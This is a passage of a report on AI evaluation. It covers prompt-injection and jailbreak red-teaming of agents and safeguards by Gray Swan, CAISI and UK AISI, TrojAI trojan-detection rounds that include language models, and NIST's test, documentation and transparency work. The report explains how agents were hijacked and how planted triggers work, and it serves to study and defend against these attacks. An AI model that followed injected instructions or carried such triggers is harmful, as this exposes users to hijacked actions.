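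Opus's 0.5% looks less reassuring given that participants eventually beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition. They beat Gemini in all 37. As in US AISI's study, the successes against Opus were unevenly spread. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, or roughly 320 per scenario. If each attempt had had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have been expected to beat it in about 30 scenarios. Participants' preference for some scenarios may explain part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder to break.

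#### How realistic the rates are

The competition made some things easier for attackers than they would be in real life. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause. The organizers also asked developers to turn off any separate filters that normally protect their models. But participants had to hijack the agent in a single turn, whereas a real attacker might build up to it gradually. Conditions also differed between models, since most ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others ran with it. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks and caution against reading them as measures of security in real use.

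The number of successful attacks also overstates how many different weaknesses participants found. The organizers removed exact duplicates but not near-copies. One participant wrote 63 almost identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may consist mostly of the same attack repeated. Developers training on such data should therefore care more about the variety of attacks than the number.

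#### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the organizers took 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried them on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. These rates are higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

Attacks transferred much better from secure models to insecure ones than the other way around. The 44 attacks in the collection that had succeeded against Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. An attack that defeats a well-defended model may exploit something language models have in common, such as their tendency to follow instructions. Poorly defended models are also vulnerable to simple tricks that other models resist.

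Attacks on the most secure models are especially valuable to testers, who can use them to check other developers' products, but they are also especially dangerous to publish. The public received only 95 attacks, all against Qwen, and none of them had worked on a closed-weight model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Only UK AISI and CAISI received the full data.

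#### Who ran the competition

Gray Swan ran the competition, built the tests and wrote the report. Anthropic proposed the idea and commented on the design, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. UK AISI and CAISI advised on the scoring and the scenarios. CAISI also contributed to the analysis methods and plans to use the data in its own security tests, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

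Anthropic proposed the competition and its models did best, but this isn't strong evidence of bias. The organizers gave the models random names that differed from person to person, so participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models had a similar number of attackers. Two government institutes also hold the full data and could check the results. Still, a developer that helps design a test may learn what the organizers consider important, which could help it prepare even if nobody intends to cheat.

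Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, with NIST's center still among the partners. The regular schedule is meant to keep the attacks and models current. The company also launched a $300,000 challenge with leading AI developers that October, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, describes a three-week contest in which participants attack agents in the software that customers use. Such a contest could show how much protection the surrounding software adds, which the 2025 competition could not show.

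### Finding and repairing flaws with OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published in September 2025, describe longer projects in which the institutes looked for flaws in the companies' systems and, unlike in a competition, the companies tried to fix them.

OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and software on a person's behalf, and CAISI later attacked the released version. For a separate project on safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, a model without some of its usual protections, and internal rules on what the model should refuse. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations for danger. Anthropic gave both institutes models with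 different levels of protection, from none to full, along with internal documents and live scores from its *classifiers*, AI filters that look for jailbreaks. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then add the defenses one at a time.

CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that CyberScoop later reported. It at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them, but then found a way around those protections that worked about half the time. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on the company's biological safeguards. The institutes found several kinds of request that got past the classifiers in Anthropic's system. They also found *universal jailbreaks*, which are single methods that work for many harmful requests.

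OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Some of UK AISI's reports led it to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its rules or to train the classifiers further. Anthropic patched some of its weaknesses, but it redesigned part of its safeguards in response to one of the universal jailbreaks because a patch would have stopped only that method. It was still using another finding to improve its safeguards when it published its account. Anthropic didn't say how long any of the repairs took.

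The institutes tested the safeguards again after the companies repaired them. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week from May to August 2025, and each new round of attacks targeted the strengthened safeguards. Anthropic kept in daily contact with the testers during the most important periods. OpenAI said that by the end of its rapid testing with UK AISI, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and triggered so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have been banned first. UK AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. The quickest repair, to ChatGPT Agent, has the least public evidence that it worked, because OpenAI didn't say whether CAISI retested the agent afterward.

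#### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Almost all public information about these projects comes from the two companies whose products the institutes tested. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, though it confirms that both companies provided in-depth access. Elsewhere, UK AISI wrote that its biological safeguard tests with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

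The companies' basic claims are quite believable, because both institutes publicly endorsed the accounts and OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a flaw that could have let someone take over a customer's session. It is harder to judge how well the repairs worked. Companies prefer to write about flaws they have fixed, and neither company said how many reported flaws remained open. OpenAI also said that UK AISI considered its safeguards much stronger by the end, but UK AISI published no measurements with its own announcement.

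Access also makes the findings harder to interpret. OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI had information and privileges that real attackers lack, so some of the flaws would have been much harder for a criminal to find. However, criminals outnumber the testers and can keep looking for flaws after a project ends.

### Security results from 2026

Testers kept getting past AI safeguards in 2026. A UK AISI team got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking advice after about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team passed its findings to the companies, which tried to fix the problems and reported back. The security company Penligent reported that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of tests before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, and that UK AISI expected to find more even after OpenAI had addressed the known ones.

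OpenAI has automated much of its own search for weaknesses. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 hours of computing time to search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running a single chip for about 80 years. It also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to catch old flaws that return. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement against those attacks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also resisted known attacks well until US AISI and UK AISI wrote new ones for it. Results from outside testers using new attacks would therefore be more convincing.

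Some developers' models lack strong safeguards. When UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build attacks or break into the simulated network. The evaluators could therefore measure its hacking ability without a special version from Moonshot, but a criminal could also try to use the model for hacking without one.

Agent hijacking remains harder to prevent than simpler attacks. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly in the chat. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded on average between 2.9% and 3.8% of the time for the three versions of GPT-5.6, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If the 3.8% rate applied equally to every case, an attacker with 25 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 62% of the time. The true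 figure could be much lower if a few weak cases account for most of the successes.

These rates and the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition come from tests with different attacks, scenarios and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic's older model is more secure. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that an attack success rate may differ when testers repeat a session, and that comparing different applications by this number alone can mislead.

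#### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

A success rate also treats a minor failure and a disastrous one as equal. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
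- how many different hacking tasks it works for
- how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers could discover or obtain it.

If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it normally gets a 0 regardless of the other three. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell, even though the model's answer and the attack success rate would be unchanged.

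Anthropic hopes governments and developers will use a common scale to discuss such findings, and has asked for comments on the draft. A shared scale would help an institute explain why one flaw needs immediate repair and another can wait. But the ratings still require judgment, particularly about what attackers can already do. Anthropic has since reported that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. That finding would be more convincing if an outside tester had applied the scale and reached the same conclusion.

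## Robustness tests open to many developers

NIST's center tests the security of agents and safeguards with a few companies at a time, but NIST also runs tests that almost any developer can enter. For these open tests, NIST keeps the test data secret, accepts systems from developers and scores them all the same way. It used this method long before chatbots existed, most famously for face recognition.

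### Face recognition

NIST held its first Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2000 and has run the tests continuously since 2017. Since 2023, the part that covers recognizing people has been called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. A vendor submits a compiled program, which people can't easily read, so the vendor doesn't have to reveal how its product works. NIST runs the program on its own computers, using large collections of photos that the vendor has never seen, such as visa photos and police mugshots.

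In the simplest test, the program compares two photos and gives them a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the program treats the photos as showing the same person. It makes a *false match* when it accepts two different people as one, and a *false non-match* when it fails to recognize the same person in both photos. A vendor could avoid nearly all false matches by raising the threshold, but the program would turn away more legitimate travelers at an airport gate. NIST therefore sets every program to the same low rate of false matches and compares how many false non-matches remain. NIST also measures similar errors when a program searches a database for a face.

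Vendors agree beforehand that NIST will publish their results by name, so they can't enter and then hide a bad score. Buyers can compare how competing products did on the same photos.

NIST reported in 2018 that the best programs failed to find the right person in 0.2% of database searches, down from 4% in 2014. It attributed the gain mainly to a new generation of neural networks, so testing doesn't account for all of it, but the tests showed which vendors had improved and by how much.

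In July 2020, NIST tested how well face recognition programs handled the masks people were wearing during the pandemic. It digitally added masks to existing photos and ran 89 programs that vendors had submitted before having much time to adapt them. The most accurate programs failed to match two photos of the same person about 0.3% of the time without masks and about 5% of the time with them. Many otherwise good programs failed on 20% to 50% of the masked pairs. By the end of the year, vendors had submitted new versions, some of which were among the most accurate on masked faces.

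An average score can also hide large differences between groups of people. In 2019, NIST studied 189 programs from 99 developers and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some programs from Asian developers didn't have this problem with Asian faces, possibly because of their training photos.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

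On July 27, 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies the same method to current AI models. Kelley reported that it would begin with image analysis by models that handle both pictures and text. Model providers can submit a model and learn how it compares with others. Data providers can submit a useful task and a data set that nobody else can access, and learn how well leading models do the task. For example, a hospital could find out which model reads its scans best without giving the scans to any AI company.

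NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, and lower scores are better in all three. By mid-August, NIST's *AITE Test Results* contained scores for only one model, called "Example Model 1".

| Test | What the model has to do | Cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Judge from a chart whether a tiny electronic device has formed one dot, two dots or none | 641 | 0.27 |
| Human genome | Judge from an image whether a list of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | 0.56 |
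| Public safety | Judge from three video frames whether an emergency or similar event is happening | 3,000 | 0.07 |

The genome result is very poor. The score is the average of two error rates, for wrongly accepting a list and for wrongly rejecting one. A model that accepted every list would score 0.5, the average of 100% and 0%. Example Model 1 did worse than a program that gives the same answer every time, and the margin of uncertainty is too small to explain the difference. The public safety score looks much better, but its meaning depends on how heavily NIST weights missed events against false alarms.

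Anyone who accepts the rules can take part. NIST protects submitted models and data as "controlled unclassified information", a government category for sensitive material that isn't secret. When it posts results, it names the organizations behind the models. NIST (2026) plans to expand from three tests to hundreds, but will accept very few new tests and models in the first phase. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's performance on the current tasks may not carry over to others.

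Leading AI companies may be harder to attract than face recognition vendors. A vendor can send NIST a program that no one can use without unlocking it, but a leading AI model usually runs on its developer's servers. NIST therefore again has to find a way to protect both the model and the test questions.

### TrojAI and hidden triggers

NIST has also used secret data to test software that inspects AI models for trojans. A *trojan* is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Majurski, Juba and colleagues give the example of a system that reads traffic signs in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*. An attacker adds a few stop signs with yellow squares to the training data, labeled as speed limit signs. The trained system reads ordinary stop signs correctly, so normal testing doesn't reveal the problem, but anyone can make it misread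 a stop sign by putting a yellow sticker on the sign.

IARPA, the intelligence research agency, announced the TrojAI program in 2019 and started it in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the program's final report, explains that organizations often use models trained by someone else and can't check the training data. IARPA therefore wanted tools that could find a trojan by examining the finished model. It funded four teams, which included the chip designer Arm, the contractor Peraton and several universities. Other researchers could also take part.

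#### How the rounds worked

For each round, NIST and its testing partners trained a new set of models and planted trojans in about half of them. They released some of the models for practice and kept the rest secret. Each team packaged its detector with all the software it needed and shared it with NIST online. NIST ran the detector on a machine with no network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard. IARPA wanted detectors that worked automatically, and keeping the test models secret prevented teams from inspecting them by hand.

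The testers produced 19,264 models over the course of the program:

| Type of model | Data sets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as answering questions | 6 | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as spotting malicious files | 6 | 2,568 |
| Agents that learn by trial and error | 4 | 1,912 |
| Finding objects in images | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

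A common measure in these rounds was *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen model with a trojan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. NIST also reported cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions.

#### What the detectors could do

The teams developed two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and did best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a trojan are too faint to stand out. *Trigger inversion* works backward from a model's behavior to reconstruct a possible trigger. It takes much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition.

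A perfect score could be misleading. In an April 2024 round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams had a ROC-AUC of 1. But the secret set contained only 12 models, and the testers had included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers tried these detectors on models with less reliable trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A similar change had made little difference in an earlier question-answering round, with a median drop of less than 0.05. Unreliable trojans are still dangerous because an attacker who can retry the trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

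Small choices by the testers also affected how easy a trojan was to find. In the models from the April 2024 round, researchers used a simple classifier to look for signs of the trojan in the model's internal activity. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the testers had trained the model to give the malicious response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. A real attacker would presumably choose the option that was harder to detect.

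The program ultimately found that detectors that worked on images often failed on language and took a lot of work to adapt. In the later rounds, teams also tried to remove trojans. They could reduce the danger, but couldn't be sure that a repaired model was clean. Some models had "natural trojans", which nobody had planted. If most cows in the training photos stand on grass, for example, a model may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker could exploit that mistake.

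Reese and colleagues consider today's large language models an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed word. They advise organizations to combine several defenses, including checking where data and models came from, filtering model inputs, and monitoring what models do. They acknowledge that fewer outside researchers took part than they had hoped, although others continued to use the published data sets.

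### Shared tools for testing attacks

Developers can also test their own models with Dioptra, free software from NIST. Version 1.0 was released in July 2024. A user chooses a model, some data, an attack and perhaps a defense. Dioptra runs the experiment and records the settings so others can repeat it. For example, a carmaker could measure how many road signs its system misreads as an attacker changes more of each image, then check whether retraining reduces the errors.

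A company using Dioptra doesn't have to show its model or results to anyone. This is convenient for early testing, but it leaves customers without an independent score. The company also chooses the attacks and might leave out the most damaging one.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, can help with that choice. NIST published it in January 2024 and updated it in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The main types of attack on systems that classify or predict are:

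- *Evasion*, in which the attacker alters the input to a finished model, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.
- *Poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. TrojAI's trojans belong here.
- *Privacy attacks*, in which the attacker tries to extract information about the training data or the model.

For generative AI, the taxonomy also covers jailbreaks and the hidden instructions that hijack agents.

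Staff from NIST, Northeastern University and Robust Intelligence, a security company that Cisco later bought, wrote the first edition of the taxonomy. Staff from the US and British AI institutes joined them for the second. Security companies know which attacks their customers face, but because they sell protection, they also benefit if official guidance makes those attacks seem important. The risk of bias seems fairly small, since the taxonomy doesn't score products and draws on published research that others can check.

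### Tests without an answer key

In TrojAI, the testers knew the right answer because they had planted the trojans themselves. Testers of language models often can't know the right answer. BENGAL, IARPA's newer program, is partly about faulty reasoning, and experienced intelligence analysts may disagree about whether a model's reasoning is sound. When NIST outlined the consortium's work on BENGAL in July 2026, it didn't specify any test data or scoring method.

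NIST's ARIA program relies on people's judgments when there is no answer key. Five organizations entered seven applications in its pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST used three harmless scenarios to represent more serious risks:

- In *TV Spoilers*, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information.
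- In *Meal Planner*, it had to respect the user's diet and preferences. This represented the risks of personalization, such as harmful bias.
- In *Pathfinder*, it had to give accurate travel advice. This represented the risk that a model confidently states something false.

NIST tested the applications in three ways. In *model testing*, it sent prepared prompts, such as a request for Fourth of July hamburgers that accounted for a nut allergy. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to suggest a drive from San Diego to Honolulu. Making it withhold information it should have given also counted as a success. In *field testing*, people used the application much as they might at home, choosing their own series, meal or trip, and then answered questions about the experience.

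NIST (2025) reported that seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues. In 267 calibrated judgments, for which the annotators had probably agreed on how to apply the question, they found that the application had broken a rule in 49 (18%). In the uncalibrated judgments, they couldn't decide in 15% of the cases where they considered the question. Red teamers were deliberately trying to cause failures, so the 18% doesn't estimate how often these applications fail in ordinary use.

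#### How a measurement tree works

NIST combined the judgments with a *measurement tree*, in which individual ratings are at the bottom and each level above summarizes the one below. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe trees for three of the applications, using ratings from annotators, 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. For the meal planner, the calculation went as follows:

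1. NIST converted every rating to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk.
2. It combined the ratings for each question. In model testing, the annotators' five questions had scores of 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95.
3. It averaged these to get 6.30 for model testing, where there were no users to ask.
4. In red teaming, the annotators' score was 3.74 and the testers' was 3.05, for an average of 3.39. In field testing, the scores were 3.56 and 2.03, for an average of 2.80.
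5. It took the highest of the three results, 6.30, as the overall score.

The other two trees used the same method:

| Score (higher means more risk) | Pathfinder | TV Spoilers | Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score prevents an average from hiding a serious problem in one kind of test, but it also means a few ratings can determine the result. The meal planner's 6.30 came from a small number of scripted prompts, and a simple average of the three tests would have been about 4.2. The main advantage of publishing the whole tree along with the final number is that readers can see this.

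The tree doesn't show why annotators rated the meal planner much worse in model testing than ordinary users did in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed problems, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may have been unrealistic. The explanation matters for someone with a nut allergy. If users overlook dangerous ingredients, their good ratings don't show that the application is safe, but if the prompts were unrealistic, it may be safer than its score suggests.

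Greenberg and colleagues caution against using the scores to rank the three models, because each model did a different task and the trees don't yet include margins of uncertainty. All three models shared some weaknesses, particularly unnatural dialogue, unnecessary information and broken rules.

NIST doesn't intend ARIA to certify products. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's Mark Przybocki described an approach that balances general tests with tests for particular settings. Future versions are meant to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they will accept. A hospital, for instance, might give more weight to false statements than to awkward dialogue. But two organizations that weight the same ratings differently will get different scores, so they would also need to publish their weights. In September 2026, NIST issued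 a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

### From real uses in finance to test scenarios

Television spoilers are a convenient substitute for private data in tests, but a bank may doubt that they reveal much about its own risks. NIST and Carnegie Mellon University have therefore developed a way to turn real uses of AI into test scenarios. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) suspect that AI often does worse at work than in the laboratory partly because test scenarios are unrealistic. They began with finance because the industry is technologically advanced and has experience managing risk.

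Experts from the industry filled in a worksheet for each use. It asked for the use itself, the sector, the people affected, the intended outcomes, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures of success. The researchers collected six examples:

- strengthening cyber defenses
- helping programmers work faster
- bringing together information about financial crime
- preparing reports of suspicious activity
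- writing credit memos, which banks use to assess loans
- supporting call center staff.

A language model then helped expand these into 107 detailed scenarios. People reviewed its work in three stages, checking first the titles and short descriptions, then the users, risks, benefits and measures, and finally the full stories and the purpose of each test. In an invented example, a bank employee asks an AI system to draft a report on a series of cash deposits, and the testers check whether it leaves out a transaction or accuses the wrong customer.

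The human reviews matter because a language model can easily produce scenarios that sound plausible but would never happen in a bank. It may also write many versions of the same idea, so the 107 scenarios may cover fewer than 107 different risks. Choong and colleagues prepared the scenarios for future tests and haven't yet shown that scores on them predict performance at work better than ordinary benchmarks do. They designed the method to work in other industries too.

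### Aging tests and secret data

A fixed test becomes less useful as systems improve. Once the best face recognition programs rarely fail on good photos, for example, those photos no longer show which program is better. NIST can add harder material, as it did with masks and with each new TrojAI round, but scores from different data sets aren't directly comparable. It can partly solve this by keeping the submitted systems and running them on the new data, as TrojAI's researchers did when they tried old detectors on less reliable trojans. Rerunning is much harder with a chatbot on a company's servers, because the company may have changed or withdrawn it.

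Another possible objection is that outsiders cannot check secret data. If an expert mislabeled a photo, every system that answers correctly loses a point, and nobody outside NIST can discover the mistake. Public benchmarks have such errors too, but researchers can find them, as the Princeton team did when it corrected the answer key of a customer-service benchmark.

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training a system on them. This is a strong reason for secrecy when testing language models, which learn from so much of the internet that a developer may include a public test by accident. But secrecy doesn't fully prevent developers from adapting to a test. If a team submits many versions and keeps the one with the best score, that version may just happen to suit the hidden questions.

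NIST dealt with both problems in TrojAI. It used a separate *holdout* set of models, which didn't count toward the leaderboard, to check whether detectors had merely adapted to the main test. In the first full round, several teams also met the target on the holdout set, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). NIST then prepared both secret sets for publication so that outsiders could examine the data once it was no longer needed for the competition.

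Publishing old tests will be harder for AITE, because it is partly meant for data that its owners want to keep private. An outside laboratory could still inspect a sample of the labels under a confidentiality agreement.

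## Documentation as a means of transparency

Transparency depends on what people outside the company can learn, so an evaluator has to read what the developer has published and check whether the information exists, whether it is accurate and usable, and whether anything important is missing. Testers can't measure transparency by running the system and counting its failures, as they do for robustness.

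Accuracy is usually the hardest of these to judge. Suppose a developer writes that it removed all phone numbers from its training data. The statement is clear and fills the right box on the form, but only someone who can search the data can check it. The developer may also be mistaken, for example if its filter missed numbers written out in words. An evaluator who only checks that every box is filled in would not notice that the statement was false, whether or not the developer knew.

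### NIST's templates for datasets and models

Many developers describe a model on a *model card*, a document that covers its purpose, performance and limits. In July 2026, NIST released draft templates for such cards as one of its zero drafts. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, set out eight main fields for a model. They didn't sort the fields by how easily an outsider could verify them, but the differences are large:

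| Field | What it covers | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Name, version, developer | Compare them with the model on offer |
| Intended use | Tasks, limitations, unsuitable uses | Test the stated limitations |
| Usage rights and restrictions | License, payments, owners | Read the license |
| Design | Structure, inputs and outputs | Inspect the weights, if available |
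| Training | Data and procedures | Examine the data and the company's records |
| Evaluation | Test methods, results, risks | Repeat the tests |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Updates, incidents, retirement | Compare with known incidents, or ask for internal logs |
| Governance | Policies, reviews, funding | Ask for certificates and interview staff |

The dataset template has seven fields. Most match those for models, but "composition and provenance" replaces design and training. Anyone with a copy of a dataset can count its records and look for wrong labels or personal information, but checking whether the people in it consented is much harder.

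Amironesei and Dunietz advise companies to divide the work of writing a card among several employees. The engineers who collected the data or ran the tests should describe their own work as they go, while a "documentarian" coordinates them and asks questions. A card's readers include engineers who want to build on the model, buyers, regulators and the general public, and a card that satisfies the engineers may confuse the others. A company can write separate versions for different readers, but then has to keep them all up to date.

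The templates are voluntary, and a company that claims to follow them doesn't have to disclose much. In the basic versions, only the identifying descriptors are compulsory. NIST also offers stricter "default profiles", which divide the fields into smaller ones. The default profile for models, for example, requires a short description, and the license terms if outsiders can use the model under a license. But it only recommends test results, so a card without them can still conform.

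The profiles also treat risks unevenly. They require a dataset's card to include a risk analysis if someone has publicly traced harm to the dataset, but only recommend one for a model with the same history.

The templates require so little because they have to suit a small image classifier as well as a large language model. Other organizations can write stricter profiles for their own fields, and a body that certifies cards can insist on the recommended entries. A hospital group, for instance, could require test results from every supplier.

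Amironesei and Dunietz also included two fields that could help with accuracy. The first records who reviewed the card for accuracy and when, although the reviewer may work for the developer. The second describes tests by outsiders, including whether they had access to the model's weights or only the public product. The default profile recommends the first field and leaves the second optional.

### A card for an invented agent

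The following card describes a fictional agent that answers customers' questions for an online shoe shop and can issue refunds. NIST's draft doesn't cover whole agents, but similar fields are useful for documenting one.

| Field | Vague entry | Checkable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "The latest version" | "Version 2.1, released March 3, 2026" |
| Intended use | "Helps customers with their orders" | "Answers questions in English and pays refunds of up to $100. Staff handle larger refunds." |
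| Evaluation | "Highly accurate in extensive testing" | "Made the right decision on 910 of 1,000 refund requests, one attempt each. We drew them at random from all requests in January 2026." |
| Limitations | "May occasionally make mistakes" | "Made the wrong decision on 31 of the 80 requests that included a photo" |
| Outside testing | "Independent experts have reviewed the agent" | "A security company attacked version 2.0 for two weeks through the public chat. It did not see our filters." |

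A buyer can act on the entries on the right. The agent was wrong on 39% of requests with photos and about 6% of the others, so the shop could have a person handle requests with photos. The buyer can also see that the security company tested an older version than the one on sale. The vague entries are safer for the developer because almost no test result could prove them wrong.

A checkable entry can still mislead. If the developer had deleted the most confusing requests before drawing its sample, 910 out of 1,000 would be the correct count but would make the agent look too good. Another team that repeated the test on the same 1,000 requests would probably get a similar score. The team would have to see the shop's original records to discover the problem.

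### From the outline to the draft

NIST first published its plans in September 2025. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) recommended, but did not yet require, that organizations fill in every field. The 2026 draft made the identifying descriptors compulsory but most other main fields optional. It also added fields on outside testing and on checking the card's accuracy.

Industry groups wanted NIST to keep the standard flexible. BSA (2025), a software trade association, asked for tiers of documentation and better protection of sensitive proprietary information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised NIST's process and supported voluntary, industry-led standards.

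According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, wanted more guidance on whole systems. It also asked how often organizations should update their cards and how small organizations should decide what to document. CADE reports that CDT wanted NIST to distinguish between data for initial training, fine-tuning and evaluation. The 2026 draft has fields for this.

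NIST again left out whole systems because it considers documentation practices for them less mature. The draft defines a "model" as only the structure and weights, so documentation could describe the model behind a chatbot in detail without mentioning the filter that blocks dangerous requests. This is a serious gap for agents, since the harm they can do depends heavily on their tools and permissions.

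A *system card* could fill the gap. *AI System Disclosures*, by NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, explains that such a card can show step by step how a system processes real input. NIST says the consortium's documentation group is to write templates for these cards and for tests. NIST took comments on the current draft until September 16, 2026, and said the next version might be final.

### What another team needs to repeat a test

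A score on a model card is much easier to verify if other evaluators can run the same test. They would need to know:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- the questions and the answer key
- the prompts, the tools and any internet access
- the limits on time, text and money, and the number of attempts per question
- the scoring program, or the AI model that graded the answers and its instructions
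- which runs the testers discarded, and why.

Small omissions in documentation can matter. A reader given only a score and the benchmark's name wouldn't have known that CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and other evaluators ran it without.

Testers withhold some of these details to keep test questions out of training data and to keep jailbreaks away from criminals. They can still describe the type of attack and how many attempts it took. They can also give the complete material to a second team under a confidentiality agreement, though the public then has to trust both teams.

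Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold information. A list of data sources could help competitors, and details of a filter could help attackers. If a company can't disclose a training dataset, Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that it still describe the characteristics readers are likely to need, as far as this is consistent with its objectives. That condition gives companies a lot of freedom. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an omission protects a real secret or hides something embarrassing, so a card is more useful if the company states what it left out and why.

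### How much leading developers disclose

The most detailed evidence on leading developers comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. *Foundation models* are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects.

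The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. For six that didn't, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves and used an AI agent to help find anything they had missed. Companies could then clarify their practices. A point generally means that a company has disclosed enough about a topic, not that the researchers have verified what it disclosed.

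The index's average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. These scores date from before California's disclosure law for leading developers took effect in January 2026.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers four of the five companies that NIST has named as partners in model testing: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. None is among the top scorers, which shows that a company can give government testers unusual access and still tell the public little about its models. Google, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and structure.

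Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about other things. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, even though anyone could download their main models.

Companies disclosed more about their test results than about their test methods. Wan and colleagues found that leading models go through many evaluations, but that companies often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't rule out that the models had memorized the answers.

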